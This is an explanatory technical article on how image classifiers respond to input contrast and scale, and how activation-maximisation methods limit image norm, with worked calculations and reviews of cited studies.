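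### Training on images of varied contrast

In 2019, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner tested how much of a network's tolerance to low contrast comes from training. They trained five ImageNet classifiers for five more epochs (passes through the training images) at a very low learning rate, giving each image a random contrast between 1% and 100%. The table shows the percentage of validation images each network classified correctly before and after this extra training.

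| Network | 1% contrast | 5% contrast | 15% contrast | Full contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 0 → 60 | 49 → 75 | 74 → 77 | 77 → 77 |
| ResNet-50 | 0 → 52 | 7 → 71 | 40 → 74 | 74 → 74 |
| VGG-16 | 1 → 50 | 15 → 65 | 53 → 70 | 70 → 71 |
| NASNetMobile | 0 → 45 | 27 → 70 | 66 → 71 | 73 → 73 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0 → 40 | 5 → 66 | 38 → 69 | 71 → 71 |

At 5% contrast, the original Inception-V3 was seven times as accurate as the original ResNet-50, but after the extra training their accuracies differed by only four percentage points. Most of the improvement came in the first epoch, and the training did not reduce accuracy at full contrast.

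Results from the networks that Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner trained from scratch support the same conclusion. Networks trained on varied contrast kept their full accuracy down to 5% contrast, regardless of architecture. Among the others, the training algorithm mattered more than the architecture. Networks trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, handled low contrast better than those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent.

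Besides these training runs, another result counts against the explanation that Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner based on the first max pooling in 2018. The 2019 paper repeated the strongest-kernel measurement on VGG-16, separating images that the network still recognised at low contrast from those it didn't. The share of positions with an unchanged strongest kernel fell by about the same amount in both groups, so this drop can't explain why the network recognises some low-contrast images and not others.

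It is still unclear what the extra training changed inside the networks. The kernel weights before and after had a correlation above 99.9%, and the largest differences were in the first layers. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner describe the average difference as about 1% of a typical weight, but they list averages between 0.0004 and 0.0025 and a typical weight of roughly 0.01, which makes the difference 4% to 25%. In ResNet-50, the convolutions that mix channels without combining neighbouring positions stood out, but they too behaved alike on successes and failures. These kernel comparisons don't isolate the biases or the stored means and standard deviations of batch normalisation, which determine how far a network departs from a proportional response. A small change in any of these could have a large effect at 5% contrast, where the rescaling identity makes every bias count twenty times as much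 (with the first-layer bias adjusted where mid-grey isn't the zero point).

Contrast training should flatten the curves of deep units, because a classifier's loss is low only when it gives the correct class a high probability. Suppose the scores of two classes differ by 10 at full contrast. In a proportional network they would differ by 0.5 at 5% contrast, giving the correct class a probability of only 62%. The loss on the faint image would be 0.47, compared with almost zero on the original. Training can reduce this loss by increasing the difference for faint images, which requires the curve to rise early and then level off. The first layer's weighted sums can't level off, so the flattening has to develop in later layers. Ordinary training photographs also vary in contrast, which would have a similar but weaker effect. This is an inference from the loss function, and nobody seems to have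 compared scaling curves before and after contrast training.

Training can also tie a network to one input scale. *Learning to reconstruct from saturated data* (2026) is about repairing signals whose peaks a sensor or recorder has cut off. In one example, a network with biases restores a signal but fails on the same signal divided by 10, because it has learned to produce part of the answer from its biases. The version without biases restores both. Markou likewise says that denoisers with biases fail outside their training range because these added constants fix an absolute scale.

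### A constant decision doesn't require constant units

Accuracy at low contrast shows whether a network's decision is stable, not whether its units are. Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, provide the clearest example. They trained networks with and without biases and multiplied the test images by factors from 1 down to 0.0001. These are the accuracies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

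| Factor s | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4% | 73.8% |
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| 0.1 | 47.3% | 73.8% |
| 0.05 | 21.8% | 73.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 73.8% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 73.8% |

The bias-free network's decisions never change with input scale, even though every active unit has an exponent of 1, so its activations at s = 0.001 are a thousandth of their original size. A network that normalises each image right after a bias-free first layer would have equally stable decisions, with exponents close to 0. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner's networks may have become more tolerant either because their deep units levelled off, as the loss function suggests, or because their effective biases shrank until the responses were nearly proportional to scale.

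In networks with biases, accuracy falls to 0.1% as s approaches zero, the same as choosing one of the thousand classes for every image. Training on scaled copies doesn't prevent this. Geng and colleagues added copies at all the factors in their test, and the networks with biases still did poorly at 0.001 and below. In any such network, a(sx) approaches a(0) as s approaches zero, so training can only lower the scale at which the biases dominate.

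### Inputs unlike the training data

A different explanation is based on how familiar the input is. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that a network's output often moves towards a constant as its inputs become more "out-of-distribution", meaning systematically different from the training data. This constant is close to the best guess the network could make without looking at the input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each class in the training data.

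Researchers computed each layer's weighted sums without the bias, averaged their squared length, and divided the average for unusual inputs by the average for ordinary ones. In the later layers, this ratio fell as inputs became more unusual, and it fell further with each layer. The features of unusual inputs also lay less within the directions to which the next layer's weights respond most strongly. When the researchers set the features in a late layer to zero, so that only the remaining biases produced the output, the output was close to the best constant guess. So unusual inputs match the weights poorly, the signal shrinks from layer to layer, and the biases determine the output.

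Kang and colleagues never tested input scale on its own, so their finding may not apply to very faint or very strong images, even though these are also unlike the training data. Their layer-by-layer measurements used rotated handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, and drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects. They also evaluated outputs on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted photographs that includes reduced contrast, but they combined the corruptions instead of reporting contrast separately. Rotation leaves the length of the input nearly unchanged, and added noise usually increases it, so a smaller input can't explain the shrinking features in those two tests.

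The mechanism also depends on the direction of the input, which scaling doesn't change. In the bias-free ReLU networks that Kang and colleagues use for their proofs, halving or doubling an image halves or doubles the features in every layer, so the relative loss of magnitude doesn't grow from layer to layer as it does for rotated digits. Their proofs also cover only inputs of length 1 or less. Hein and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about confidence far from the training data, but the two results are compatible because Hein and colleagues consider inputs whose length grows without limit while their direction stays fixed.

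Blank images, the result of scaling an input to zero, partly test whether accumulated biases always give the best constant guess. If they do, a classifier trained on equally frequent classes should assign those classes similar probabilities for a blank image. Geng and colleagues found that standard ResNets, EfficientNet and a vision transformer assign much higher probabilities to certain classes when the image is all zeros. In *ConwayNet*, a network for handwritten digits assigns every uniform image to the same class with a probability of 1.00, although its unusual first layer outputs −1 everywhere for such images, not 0. Kang and colleagues may have found a different result because they set a late layer to zero, which leaves only the last few biases, whereas a blank image lets the biases of every layer contribute.

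Features don't always shrink on unfamiliar images either. Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. Adversarial images, which are slightly altered to mislead a network, produced larger features in every layer of a digit classifier. Scattered extreme pixels did the same in a network that estimates age from faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. More recent results conflict. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce features closer to zero. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) compared many ImageNet models and found that natural photographs of unfamiliar objects tend to produce even larger features than ImageNet photographs do. Deep features therefore often shrink on unfamiliar images, but this pattern can't predict the effect of input scale.

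### Predictions for weaker and stronger inputs

The accounts make different predictions, most of which nobody has tested in the hidden layers of a trained classifier. The last row applies Kang and colleagues' finding to scale, which goes beyond their evidence.

| Account | Scaling down | Scaling up |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated biases, ReLU | Deep layers stop shrinking first and settle at a level set by the biases | Exponents rise towards 1, in deep layers last |
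| Repeated compression, tanh | Little change in deep layers | Little change in deep layers |
| Training on varied contrast | Decisions hold within the training range, probably with flattened deep units, then biases take over | No prediction above the training range |
| Distance from the training data | Features shrink more in each successive layer | Features shrink more in each successive layer |

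Halving a photograph's contrast around the zero point would distinguish two of these explanations. If biases are the cause, activations should shrink less in deeper layers, as in the random ReLU network above, where their typical size falls to 56% in the first layer but only to 87% in the twentieth. If unfamiliarity is the cause, they should shrink more in deeper layers. The GoogLeNet curves favour the first pattern, since those of the deepest Inception layer flatten as the input nears full strength, but those photographs were faded towards black rather than the zero point.

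Stronger inputs are harder to test. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner only reduced contrast, as did Geng and colleagues, so neither study shows whether the flattening that training may produce continues above full strength. The loss function doesn't constrain responses to inputs that never occur in training. By Hein and colleagues' lemma, activations in a ReLU network without per-image normalisation can therefore still grow after a plateau.

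## Why does activation maximisation need a limit on input size, and which limits are used?

Activation maximisation searches for the image that a unit responds to most. If the unit's activation keeps growing with input scale, no such image exists, because scaling up any image increases the activation. Researchers therefore limit the image's magnitude, and different limits can produce different patterns, even for a unit that computes a single weighted sum.

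### Gradient ascent without a limit

Activation maximisation usually works by gradient ascent. Nguyen and colleagues write one step as

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η ∇a(xₜ)

The program starts from a random image x₀ and computes the gradient of the unit's activation a with respect to every pixel. It then moves the image a short way along that gradient and repeats both steps. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Researchers choose the step size η by trial and stop after a set number of steps or once the activation reaches some level.

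Each step also changes the length of the image. If the image has norm r, the squared norm after one step is

r² + 2η(x · ∇a) + η²‖∇a‖²

where ‖∇a‖ is the length of the gradient. By the definition of the scaling exponent, x · ∇a equals e times a. An active unit with a positive exponent therefore lengthens the image at every step.

For a positively homogeneous unit, e is 1 and the gradient at sx is the same as at x, so the gradient doesn't weaken as the image grows. In the simplest case, a linear unit a = w · x, the gradient is always w. After t steps of size η, the image is x₀ + tηw and the activation has risen by tη‖w‖². The image's direction approaches that of w, which is the right pattern, but the final activation depends mostly on the number of steps.

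By the rescaling identity, biases matter less as the image's norm grows. If an unlimited search in a ReLU network keeps increasing the activation, it ends up searching for the pattern that would activate the neuron most if the network had no biases. That pattern may differ from the one that activates the neuron most among images with the norm of a typical photograph.

With a scale-invariant unit, the problem is different. Each step makes the image longer, and the extra length slows the search for a better pattern without raising the activation. The unit's exponent is 0, so the gradient is at right angles to the image, and a step at right angles always lengthens a vector. Differentiating a(sx) = a(x) gives ∇a(sx) = ∇a(x)/s, so the gradient shrinks as 1/r, where r is the image's length. Suppose the gradient has length 1 whenever the image has length 1, and the step size η is also 1. The first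 step turns the image by 45 degrees and lengthens it to 1.41. The gradient's length is then 0.71, so the second step turns the image by only 27 degrees. The fourth step turns it by 19 degrees and brings its length to 1.80.

Maximising a class probability instead of a class score still requires a limit on input size. A probability can't exceed 1, but in the networks that Hein and colleagues' theorem covers, it reaches 1 only in the limit of an infinitely strong image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found in *Feature Visualization* that maximising scores gave better-looking images, partly because the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes less likely.

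Most of the literature on constraining these searches is about noise rather than input size. As Olah and colleagues describe, an unconstrained search fills the image with fine-grained noise that the network responds to strongly. Some remedies for this noise also limit input size, but several popular ones don't.

### Fixing the norm

The paper that introduced activation maximisation already included a limit. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, looked for

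x* = the x that maximises a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

After each gradient step, the researchers rescaled the image to norm ρ, the average norm of the images in the dataset. They applied this method to fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 by 12 patches of natural images. The units were sigmoids, but the researchers maximised the input to the sigmoid, a weighted sum with no upper bound.

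For a homogeneous unit, an image of length ρ can be written as ρu, where u has length 1 and gives the direction. Then a(ρu) = ρ a(u), so the best direction is the same for every ρ. Doubling ρ doubles the activation and the image's contrast without changing the pattern. For a linear unit, the best image of length ρ is ρw/‖w‖, a rescaled copy of the filter w, as Erhan and colleagues note for the first layer. Rescaling the image to a fixed length during the search also helps with scale-invariant units, because it keeps the gradient from shrinking as the search goes on.

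Erhan and colleagues describe patterns of bounded norm in their text, but their formula requires the norm to equal ρ exactly. The two constraints give the same result for a homogeneous unit, because its activation always rises with input scale. They can give different results for a unit whose activation peaks and then falls as input scale grows, because only the upper bound allows an image with a norm below ρ, which may activate the unit more.

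A fixed norm doesn't keep individual pixels within the valid range. Erhan and colleagues tried restricting the pixels of the digit images to between 0 and 1, but got worse results. They argued that the restriction may be unnecessary, since the aim is to find something like a filter, not a realistic picture. Optimisation from nine random starting images usually led to roughly the same pattern.

### Penalising the norm

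Another approach maximises a(x) − R(x), where a(x) is the activation and R(x) is a penalty. Nguyen and colleagues trace penalties on extreme pixel values to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), who used the squared norm, R(x) = λ‖x‖², where the positive weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For a homogeneous unit and an image ru, the quantity to maximise is

r a(u) − λr²

Its derivative with respect to r is a(u) − 2λr, which is zero at r = a(u)/(2λ). At that norm the penalised activation is a(u)²/(4λ), so the best direction is the one with the largest a(u). The pattern is therefore the same as with a fixed norm, but the contrast now depends on the unit. With λ = 0.01, a unit with a(u) = 4 gets an image of norm 200 and an activation of 800. Doubling a(u) to 8 doubles the norm to 400 and quadruples the activation to 3,200. Two images made with the same λ may therefore differ in contrast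 only because one unit has larger weights, and their activations exaggerate the difference between the units.

In code, applying this penalty means multiplying the image by 1 − 2ηλ at each step before adding the gradient. This is usually called "weight decay" in optimisation software, because the same operation shrinks a network's weights during training.

The squared penalty doesn't suit scale-invariant units, because shrinking the image reduces the penalty without changing the activation. The penalised activation therefore keeps improving as the image shrinks towards zero, until the constant ε in the normalisation layers starts to affect the activation.

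Leaving out the square removes the finite answer for homogeneous units too. Kobayashi and Shouno (2020), in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, write their objective as a(x) − λ‖x‖ and explain that they want only a direction in the space of images. For a homogeneous unit this equals

r(a(u) − λ)

If a(u) is below λ for every direction, the best image is all zeros. If a(u) is above λ for any direction, the objective grows without limit as the image is scaled up in that direction. With λ = 5, optimisation would produce an all-zero image for the unit with a(u) = 4 and an ever-larger image for the unit with a(u) = 8.

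Kobayashi and Shouno's experiments avoided this because their procedure differed slightly from the formula. They used the Adam optimiser with a weight decay of 0.000001, which amounts to a squared penalty with λ = 0.0000005. The ideal norm for a homogeneous unit would then be a million times a(u), far too large to limit the image in practice. The number of steps in effect limited its size instead. They started from an image of zeros and took 31 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Adam rescales the gradient for each pixel separately, so a pixel value typically moves by no more than about 0.1 per step, or about 3 in all.

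Penalties on roughness can fail for the same reason. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, raised to some power β, so multiplying the image by s multiplies the penalty by s to the power β. At β = 1 the penalty grows as fast as a homogeneous unit's activation, so the best size is again either zero or unlimited. At β = 2 most patterns have a finite best size. But a uniform image has no variation, so if a unit responds to plain colour, its activation can still grow without limit. Blurring the image at every step doesn't prevent this either, since it leaves a uniform image unchanged.

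### Limiting each pixel

Displayable images have a minimum and a maximum pixel value, so these seem a natural limit. In a linear unit, each pixel contributes its weight times its value, independently of the others. The best image within this limit therefore sets every pixel with a positive weight to the maximum and every pixel with a negative weight to the minimum, regardless of the weights' magnitudes.

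If a unit weights three pixels by 3, 1 and 0.2, and each pixel must lie between −1 and 1, the image that maximises its activation is (1, 1, 1), with an activation of 4.2 and a norm of 1.73. If the norm is fixed at 1.73 instead, the best image is (1.64, 0.55, 0.11), with an activation of 5.49. The two images differ in direction by 40 degrees. In the first, the pixel with the smallest weight is as bright as the pixel with the largest.

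A common way to enforce the bounds is to optimise an unrestricted number z for each pixel and set the pixel's value to sigmoid(z), which lies between 0 and 1. Lucid, a software library that implements the method of Olah and colleagues, does this. PyTorch code in the same style, published as *Feature visualization*, converts Fourier coefficients into an image, adjusts the colours and finally applies a sigmoid.

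A sigmoid never reaches its bounds, so the result depends on how long the search runs. For a linear unit, z changes in proportion to the pixel's weight times the slope of the sigmoid, and this slope shrinks as the pixel nears its bound. Pixels with large weights approach their bounds first, and the others do so later. The table gives each pixel's difference from mid-grey, relative to that of the pixel with a weight of 3. Both searches start at mid-grey and take small steps. The step size times the number of steps is 4 for the short search and 400 for the long one.

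| Limit | Weight 3 | Weight 1 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed norm or squared-norm penalty | 1 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Sigmoid, short search | 1 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Sigmoid, long search | 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Hard pixel bounds | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Stopping early preserves some of the differences between weights, so two researchers with the same network and sigmoid can get different pictures of a unit if they stop at different points.

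Keeping pixels within their valid range also limits the norm, but only loosely. After the usual ImageNet preprocessing, the 224 by 224 image with the largest norm is pure white. Its norm is about 948, roughly 2.4 times that of a photograph whose preprocessed values have a typical size of 1.

Limits on pixel values can make a poor starting image more harmful. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (Linse, Barth and Martinetz, 2024) studies simple functions whose best image, with pixels between −1 (black) and 1 (white), is entirely white. In one of them, a pixel contributes 0.98 at white, 0.1 at black and nothing at 0. The function is positively homogeneous, so gradient ascent pushes each pixel further from 0 on the side where it started. Pixels that start slightly below 0 end up black, and the search gets stuck at a speckled image.

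With a fixed norm, the same search would also get stuck, but less badly. The image stops changing when it is proportional to the gradient, which is 0.98 for bright pixels and −0.1 for dark ones, so the dark pixels would end up about a tenth as strong as the bright ones instead of equally strong.

### A soft and a hard bound together

Mahendran and Vedaldi combine a penalty with a cut-off. Their images have values on a scale of 255 with the average subtracted. For a pixel whose three colour values form a vector of length L, the penalty is

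(L/B)^α, averaged over all pixels

with α = 6 and B = 80, a typical length for a pixel in a photograph. Any pixel longer than 2B, or 160, makes the penalty infinite. They found that without the soft part, pixels tended to pile up at the hard limit, as the calculation for a linear unit would suggest.

The sixth-power penalty is small for weak pixels and large for bright ones. A pixel of length 40 contributes 1/64, one of length 80 contributes 1, and one of length 160 contributes 64. For a linear unit and a grey image, balancing the activation against this penalty makes each pixel proportional to the fifth root of its weight. Weights of 3, 1 and 0.2 then give relative strengths of 1, 0.80 and 0.58, which lie between the fixed-norm and hard-bound results. In colour images, the penalty depends only on a pixel's length, so it reduces differences in strength between pixels but preserves the balance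 of red, green and blue within each.

The sixth power also weakens the link between a unit's responsiveness and the contrast of its image. Without other penalties, the best norm of a homogeneous unit's image grows as the fifth root of a(u), so doubling the unit's response increases the norm by only 15%. Mahendran and Vedaldi remove this effect by dividing the activation by the largest value the unit reached on ImageNet's validation images. Doubling all of a unit's weights then doubles both the activation and the value it is divided by, so the image doesn't change.

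Their full objective also includes a total variation penalty with β = 2. They scaled each term to be close to 1 for a reasonable image, which let them use the same parameter values for very different networks, including a weight of 1 on the activation term. They report that the scaling made a very significant difference, since they would otherwise have had to tune the parameters for each network.

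Mahendran and Vedaldi give two reasons for bounding pixel values. First, they claim that rescaling the image doesn't change the output of networks with normalisation layers, so nothing else would determine the image's range. This claim doesn't hold for AlexNet. Second, they consider the bound even more important for activation maximisation in networks without such layers, because increasing the range of pixel values raises activations by the same factor. This isn't exact for VGG-16, which has biases, but the bound is still needed because biases alone don't guarantee that a unit's activation has a maximum.

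### Fixing the Fourier magnitudes

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark stripes fall. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, keep the magnitudes constant and search only over the phases. In symbols,

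x = F⁻¹(m e^(iφ))

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, φ the phases and m the average magnitudes of natural images such as those in ImageNet. They call the method MACO.

MACO's main purpose was to remove noise. When Fel and colleagues applied the earlier Fourier method to a vision transformer, the images had far more energy in fine detail than photographs do. They didn't see this excess in older networks such as VGG. MACO leaves phase free because people recognise objects mainly by phase.

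The method also limits size more strictly than a fixed norm does, because it fixes the image's Fourier magnitudes. These determine the norm, so the norm stays constant, and the search can't shift strength from one frequency to another. Doubling all the magnitudes doesn't change a homogeneous unit's best phases. For a linear unit, the best phases are those of the filter, but the magnitudes come from photographs. If the unit responds to only one frequency, its gradient is zero for all the other phases, which keep their random starting values. The image then contains a photograph's worth of structure unrelated to the unit.

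The strength of the network's input can vary even when the norm of the whole image is fixed. At each step, Fel and colleagues enlarge a random crop, which covers about a quarter of the image on average, and some crops can be stronger than others. They also add uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1. The noise favours strong patterns because it obscures faint ones, so without a limit on size it would be another cause of growth in the image's norm.

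Activations can still vary widely under this limit. In FlexiViT, a vision transformer, the average class score was 5.12 with the full method. It rose to 8.18 without the cropping and a transparency mask that made little difference, and to 11.7 when the noise was removed as well. The formula gives all these images the same norm, so differences in norm can't explain the increase. The images also became less natural, as their measured distance from real photographs of the class rose from 572 to 707.

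Fel and colleagues also tested whether the images helped 174 participants predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate a unit more. Participants who saw MACO images did better than those who saw images from the earlier Fourier method, whose results did not differ significantly from those of participants who saw no images. The two methods also use different random alterations of the image, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the magnitudes. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the magnitudes has a drawback, because revealing an odd feature that a network has learned may require an image that departs from the natural spectrum.

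### Step size and normalised gradients

When no explicit limit applies, the step size and number of steps determine how strong the image becomes. Units also differ greatly in the length of their gradients, so one step size can be too small for some and too large for others. A common solution is to divide the gradient by its own length:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + μ ∇a(xₜ)/‖∇a(xₜ)‖

Each step then moves the image by exactly μ. Linse and colleagues use μ = 25 for images of 224 by 224 pixels, starting from noise on a grey background. Ten steps can add at most 250 to the norm, and 500 steps at most 12,500. An image with pixel values between −1 and 1 has a norm of at most 388. Linse and colleagues define their search over that range, but by their description, they either make no adjustment after each step or apply a weak blur and small rotations, and neither option keeps the pixel values within the range.

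Without blur or rotation, the average activation of the chosen class in their ResNet-18 rose from about 40 after 10 steps to about 300 after 500. With blur and rotation, it rose from about 30 to about 100. The search may have found better patterns in the extra steps, but it also had far more opportunity to strengthen the image, so we can't tell from these activations how much each effect contributed to the rise.

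For a scale-invariant unit, normalising the gradient speeds up the unwanted growth of the image's norm, r. Each step is at right angles to the image and has length μ, so it increases r² by μ². Starting from a norm of 388, 500 steps of length 25 increase the norm to about 680. The first step turns the image by 3.7 degrees, but the last turns it by only 2.1 degrees. Rescaling the image after every step, as Erhan and colleagues did, keeps this angle constant.

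Mahendran and Vedaldi derive their step size from the limit. They calculate the step size, B²/α, at which the soft penalty alone would cancel a typical pixel, and start with a hundredth of it, or about 10.7. They then run 300 steps, adapting the step size for each pixel value to its recent gradients. Growth is not a problem in MACO, because a phase that moves too far wraps around.

### What recent papers and software use

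There is no common default limit. Lucid and code modelled on it apply the sigmoid automatically, so researchers who use them limit pixel values whether or not they mention it. Xplique, a newer library based on Lucid, also includes the earlier Fourier method.

Two papers from 2025 state no explicit limit on input size for their visualisations. In one of them, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) adjust all the Fourier coefficients freely for 1,000 steps while randomly shifting, resizing and rotating the image. They studied three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. When they make adversarial examples, they do restrict pixels to between 0 and 1, and they keep every pixel close to its value in the original photograph.

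Searching over Fourier coefficients doesn't by itself limit the input's size. The transform is linear, so doubling the coefficients doubles the image, and a homogeneous unit's activation still has no maximum. Zhu and Cangelosi say that this representation inherently suppresses fine-grained artefacts. Olah and colleagues are more cautious, saying that it changes which direction is steepest and how fast the search moves along each frequency, but not which images are best. Random shifts and rotations don't limit size either, because they move an image's pixel values around without making them smaller.

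Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, use only a total variation penalty for VGG-16 and ResNet-18 networks trained on small photographs. They give the activation's gradient and the penalty's gradient a weight of 0.1 each. They mention the option of penalising extreme pixel values but don't use it in their experiments. The strength of their images therefore depends on the exact form of the penalty and on how long they ran the search. If the software also stretches or clips pixel values for display, readers can't tell from the published pictures how strong an input the network received.

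## How does the limit change the image found and the activations reported?

Suppose a unit responds to two patterns, A and B. At image norm r, pattern A produces an activation of r, and pattern B produces 3(r − 2), or zero when r is below 2. A search restricted to these two patterns finds A when r is below 3 and B when r is above 3.

| Norm r | Activation for A | Activation for B | Preferred pattern |
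|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | A |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | B |
| 7 | 7 | 15 | B |

If one researcher set the norm to 2 and another set it to 4, they would publish different images of the same unit, and each image would be correct for its norm.

Two hidden units are enough to produce this behaviour. One detects A without a bias, the other detects B with a bias of −2, and the unit adds the first to three times the second. A real search can also mix the patterns. If A and B are at right angles, the best image is pure A up to a norm r of about 2.77. Above that, it contains three times as much B as A and gives an activation of √10 r − 6, so the best image turns abruptly by about 72 degrees at that norm.

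Gradient ascent may miss this change. Near pure A, the detector for B is off, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. A remains a local maximum at every norm. At r = 7, a search that starts near A would stop at an activation of 7, although the best mixture gives 16.1.

With a squared-norm penalty, the choice of pattern depends on the penalty's strength λ instead. Pure A scores higher than pure B when λ is above 1/3, and lower when λ is below it. As λ falls past 1/3, the norm of the best image jumps from 1.5 to 4.5, so a slight change in λ can produce a different pattern at three times the contrast.

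A linear filter in the first layer has the same best pattern at every norm. A unit's preferred pattern can change with the norm only if the scaling curves for two patterns cross. A unit whose curves cross has no single best direction of the kind that Kobayashi and Shouno look for.

### Silent units in ResNet-50

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) built something similar into a trained ResNet-50. To each unit in one layer, the researchers added the output of an extra filter with a large negative bias, which kept that output at zero for natural images. Feature visualisations (images made by activation maximisation) usually produce much larger activations than photographs do, so the extra filter switched on during the search and steered it towards a pattern the researchers had chosen. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical visualisations, but the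 network's accuracy on ImageNet did not change.

The original unit's pattern corresponds to A and the extra filter's pattern to B. The extra filter's threshold is just above the largest response that photographs produce in it. Limiting the image's norm to that of a photograph would make the trick harder but might not prevent it, because an optimised pattern can produce a larger response in the filter than any photograph of the same norm.

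Ordinary networks also contain silent units, which no training image activates. According to Geirhos and colleagues, many are silent because batch normalisation gives them a large negative bias, a tiny weight or both. Strengthening an image reduces the influence of the biases, so a strong synthetic image could activate units that no photograph does. It is unclear how often this happens in unmodified networks.

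In another demonstration, they used pictures such as the Mona Lisa as the weights of a linear filter as large as the whole image. They made the visualisations in only 6 or 32 steps, and longer searches gave similar but oversaturated images. The pattern stayed the same as its strength grew, until the pixels approached their limits.

### How much the best image reveals

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that a unit's most and least activating images, and its activations on them, are generally not enough to predict its response to other images. This holds even for the simplest kind of unit, a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant. For such a unit, however, the result depends on the type of limit, which in their proof keeps each input value between 0 and 1.

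Suppose two units each have three inputs between −1 and 1. The first has weights of 3, 1 and 0.2, and the second has three weights of 1.4. Both respond most to (1, 1, 1), with an activation of 4.2, and least to (−1, −1, −1), with −4.2, so their visualisations are identical. But for the image (1, −1, −1), the first gives 1.8 and the second gives −1.4.

With a fixed norm, the best image is a rescaled copy of the weights, so the two units would have different best images. The gap between the highest and lowest activations then gives the length of the weight vector, and their average gives the constant, so the two extremes determine such a unit completely. Fixing the norm doesn't solve the problem of feature visualisation for deep units, because the best image at one norm can't show whether a different pattern would produce the highest activation at a larger norm.

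### Visualisations and photographs inside the same network

Geirhos and colleagues tested an unmodified network, Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). They chose ten classes at random and made ten visualisations of each class's output unit. In every layer, they compared the activations for each visualisation with those for photographs of the same class. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is high if the same units rank high and low for both images. They then rescaled the results so that 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes.

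In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored about 0, meaning that their activations were no more similar to those for a photograph of the right class than the activations for a photograph of an unrelated class were. The score rose in the last third. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation led to the same conclusion. Geirhos and colleagues argue that feature visualisations don't explain how a network processes natural images.

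The procedure Geirhos and colleagues describe doesn't equalise the norm or contrast of the visualisations and photographs, so input scale could account for part of the difference. Rank correlation is unaffected by multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same factor, but biases can change the order of the units when the input gets stronger. The effect is probably too small to explain the whole result. When Sundararajan and colleagues dimmed photographs in the same network, the pattern in one deep layer barely changed between 60% and full strength. However, the gap that Geirhos and colleagues found is mainly in earlier layers, and visualisations can be more than twice as strong as photographs, a range the dimming experiment didn't cover. Comparing the photographs with copies scaled up to the norm of the visualisations would show how much scale contributes.

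A score of 0 is also less informative in the earliest layers. Two photographs of cats rarely have edges in the same places, so they may be hardly more alike there than a cat and an aeroplane. The researchers left out a few layers where the two baselines differed by less than 0.01. They also accept that a good visualisation may have different low-level features from a photograph. The low similarity in middle layers is more informative, because units there are supposed to respond to parts of objects.

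### Do synthetic images help people more than photographs?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that strongly or weakly activate a channel of Inception-V1. The participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92% after seeing photographs (guessing would give 50%). With only one example image, the figures were 65% and 73%.

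The synthetic images almost always produced activations about ten times as large as the photographs did. Contrast alone is unlikely to explain this. The software keeps pixels within their valid range, so a synthetic image has at most about 2.4 times the norm of a typical photograph. At that ratio, a unit's exponent would have to average about 2.6 for contrast alone to make its activation ten times as large.

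Repetition may explain much of the remaining difference between synthetic images and photographs. Borowski and colleagues measured a channel by its average activation over all positions. A synthetic image can repeat a pattern everywhere, while a photograph may contain it only once. Suppose a channel has 196 positions, and a photograph produces an activation of 10 at 20 of them and zero elsewhere. The average is 1.02. A synthetic image that produces 10 at every position has an average of 10, although the highest activation is the same in both images.

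The researchers also stopped each search once the activation matched that of the photographs. The resulting images had much lower colour contrast than ordinary visualisations, looked no more like photographs and barely showed any meaningful features. Stopping early makes an image both fainter and less developed. Fading a finished visualisation until its activation matched the photographs' would separate these two effects.

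A fairer way to match activations is to search for the weakest image, the one with the smallest norm, that reaches a given activation. In the example at the start, reaching an activation of c takes a norm of c with pattern A and 2 + c/3 with pattern B. Pattern A needs the smaller norm when c is below 3, and pattern B when it is above 3, so this search makes the same switch from A to B as a search with a fixed norm.

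In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) gave people a harder task. They showed people two versions of a photograph, each with a uniform square covering a different part, and asked which version activated the unit more. People were right about 67% of the time with synthetic examples, 66% to 67% with photographs or other kinds of example, and 60% with no examples. Synthetic examples therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs.

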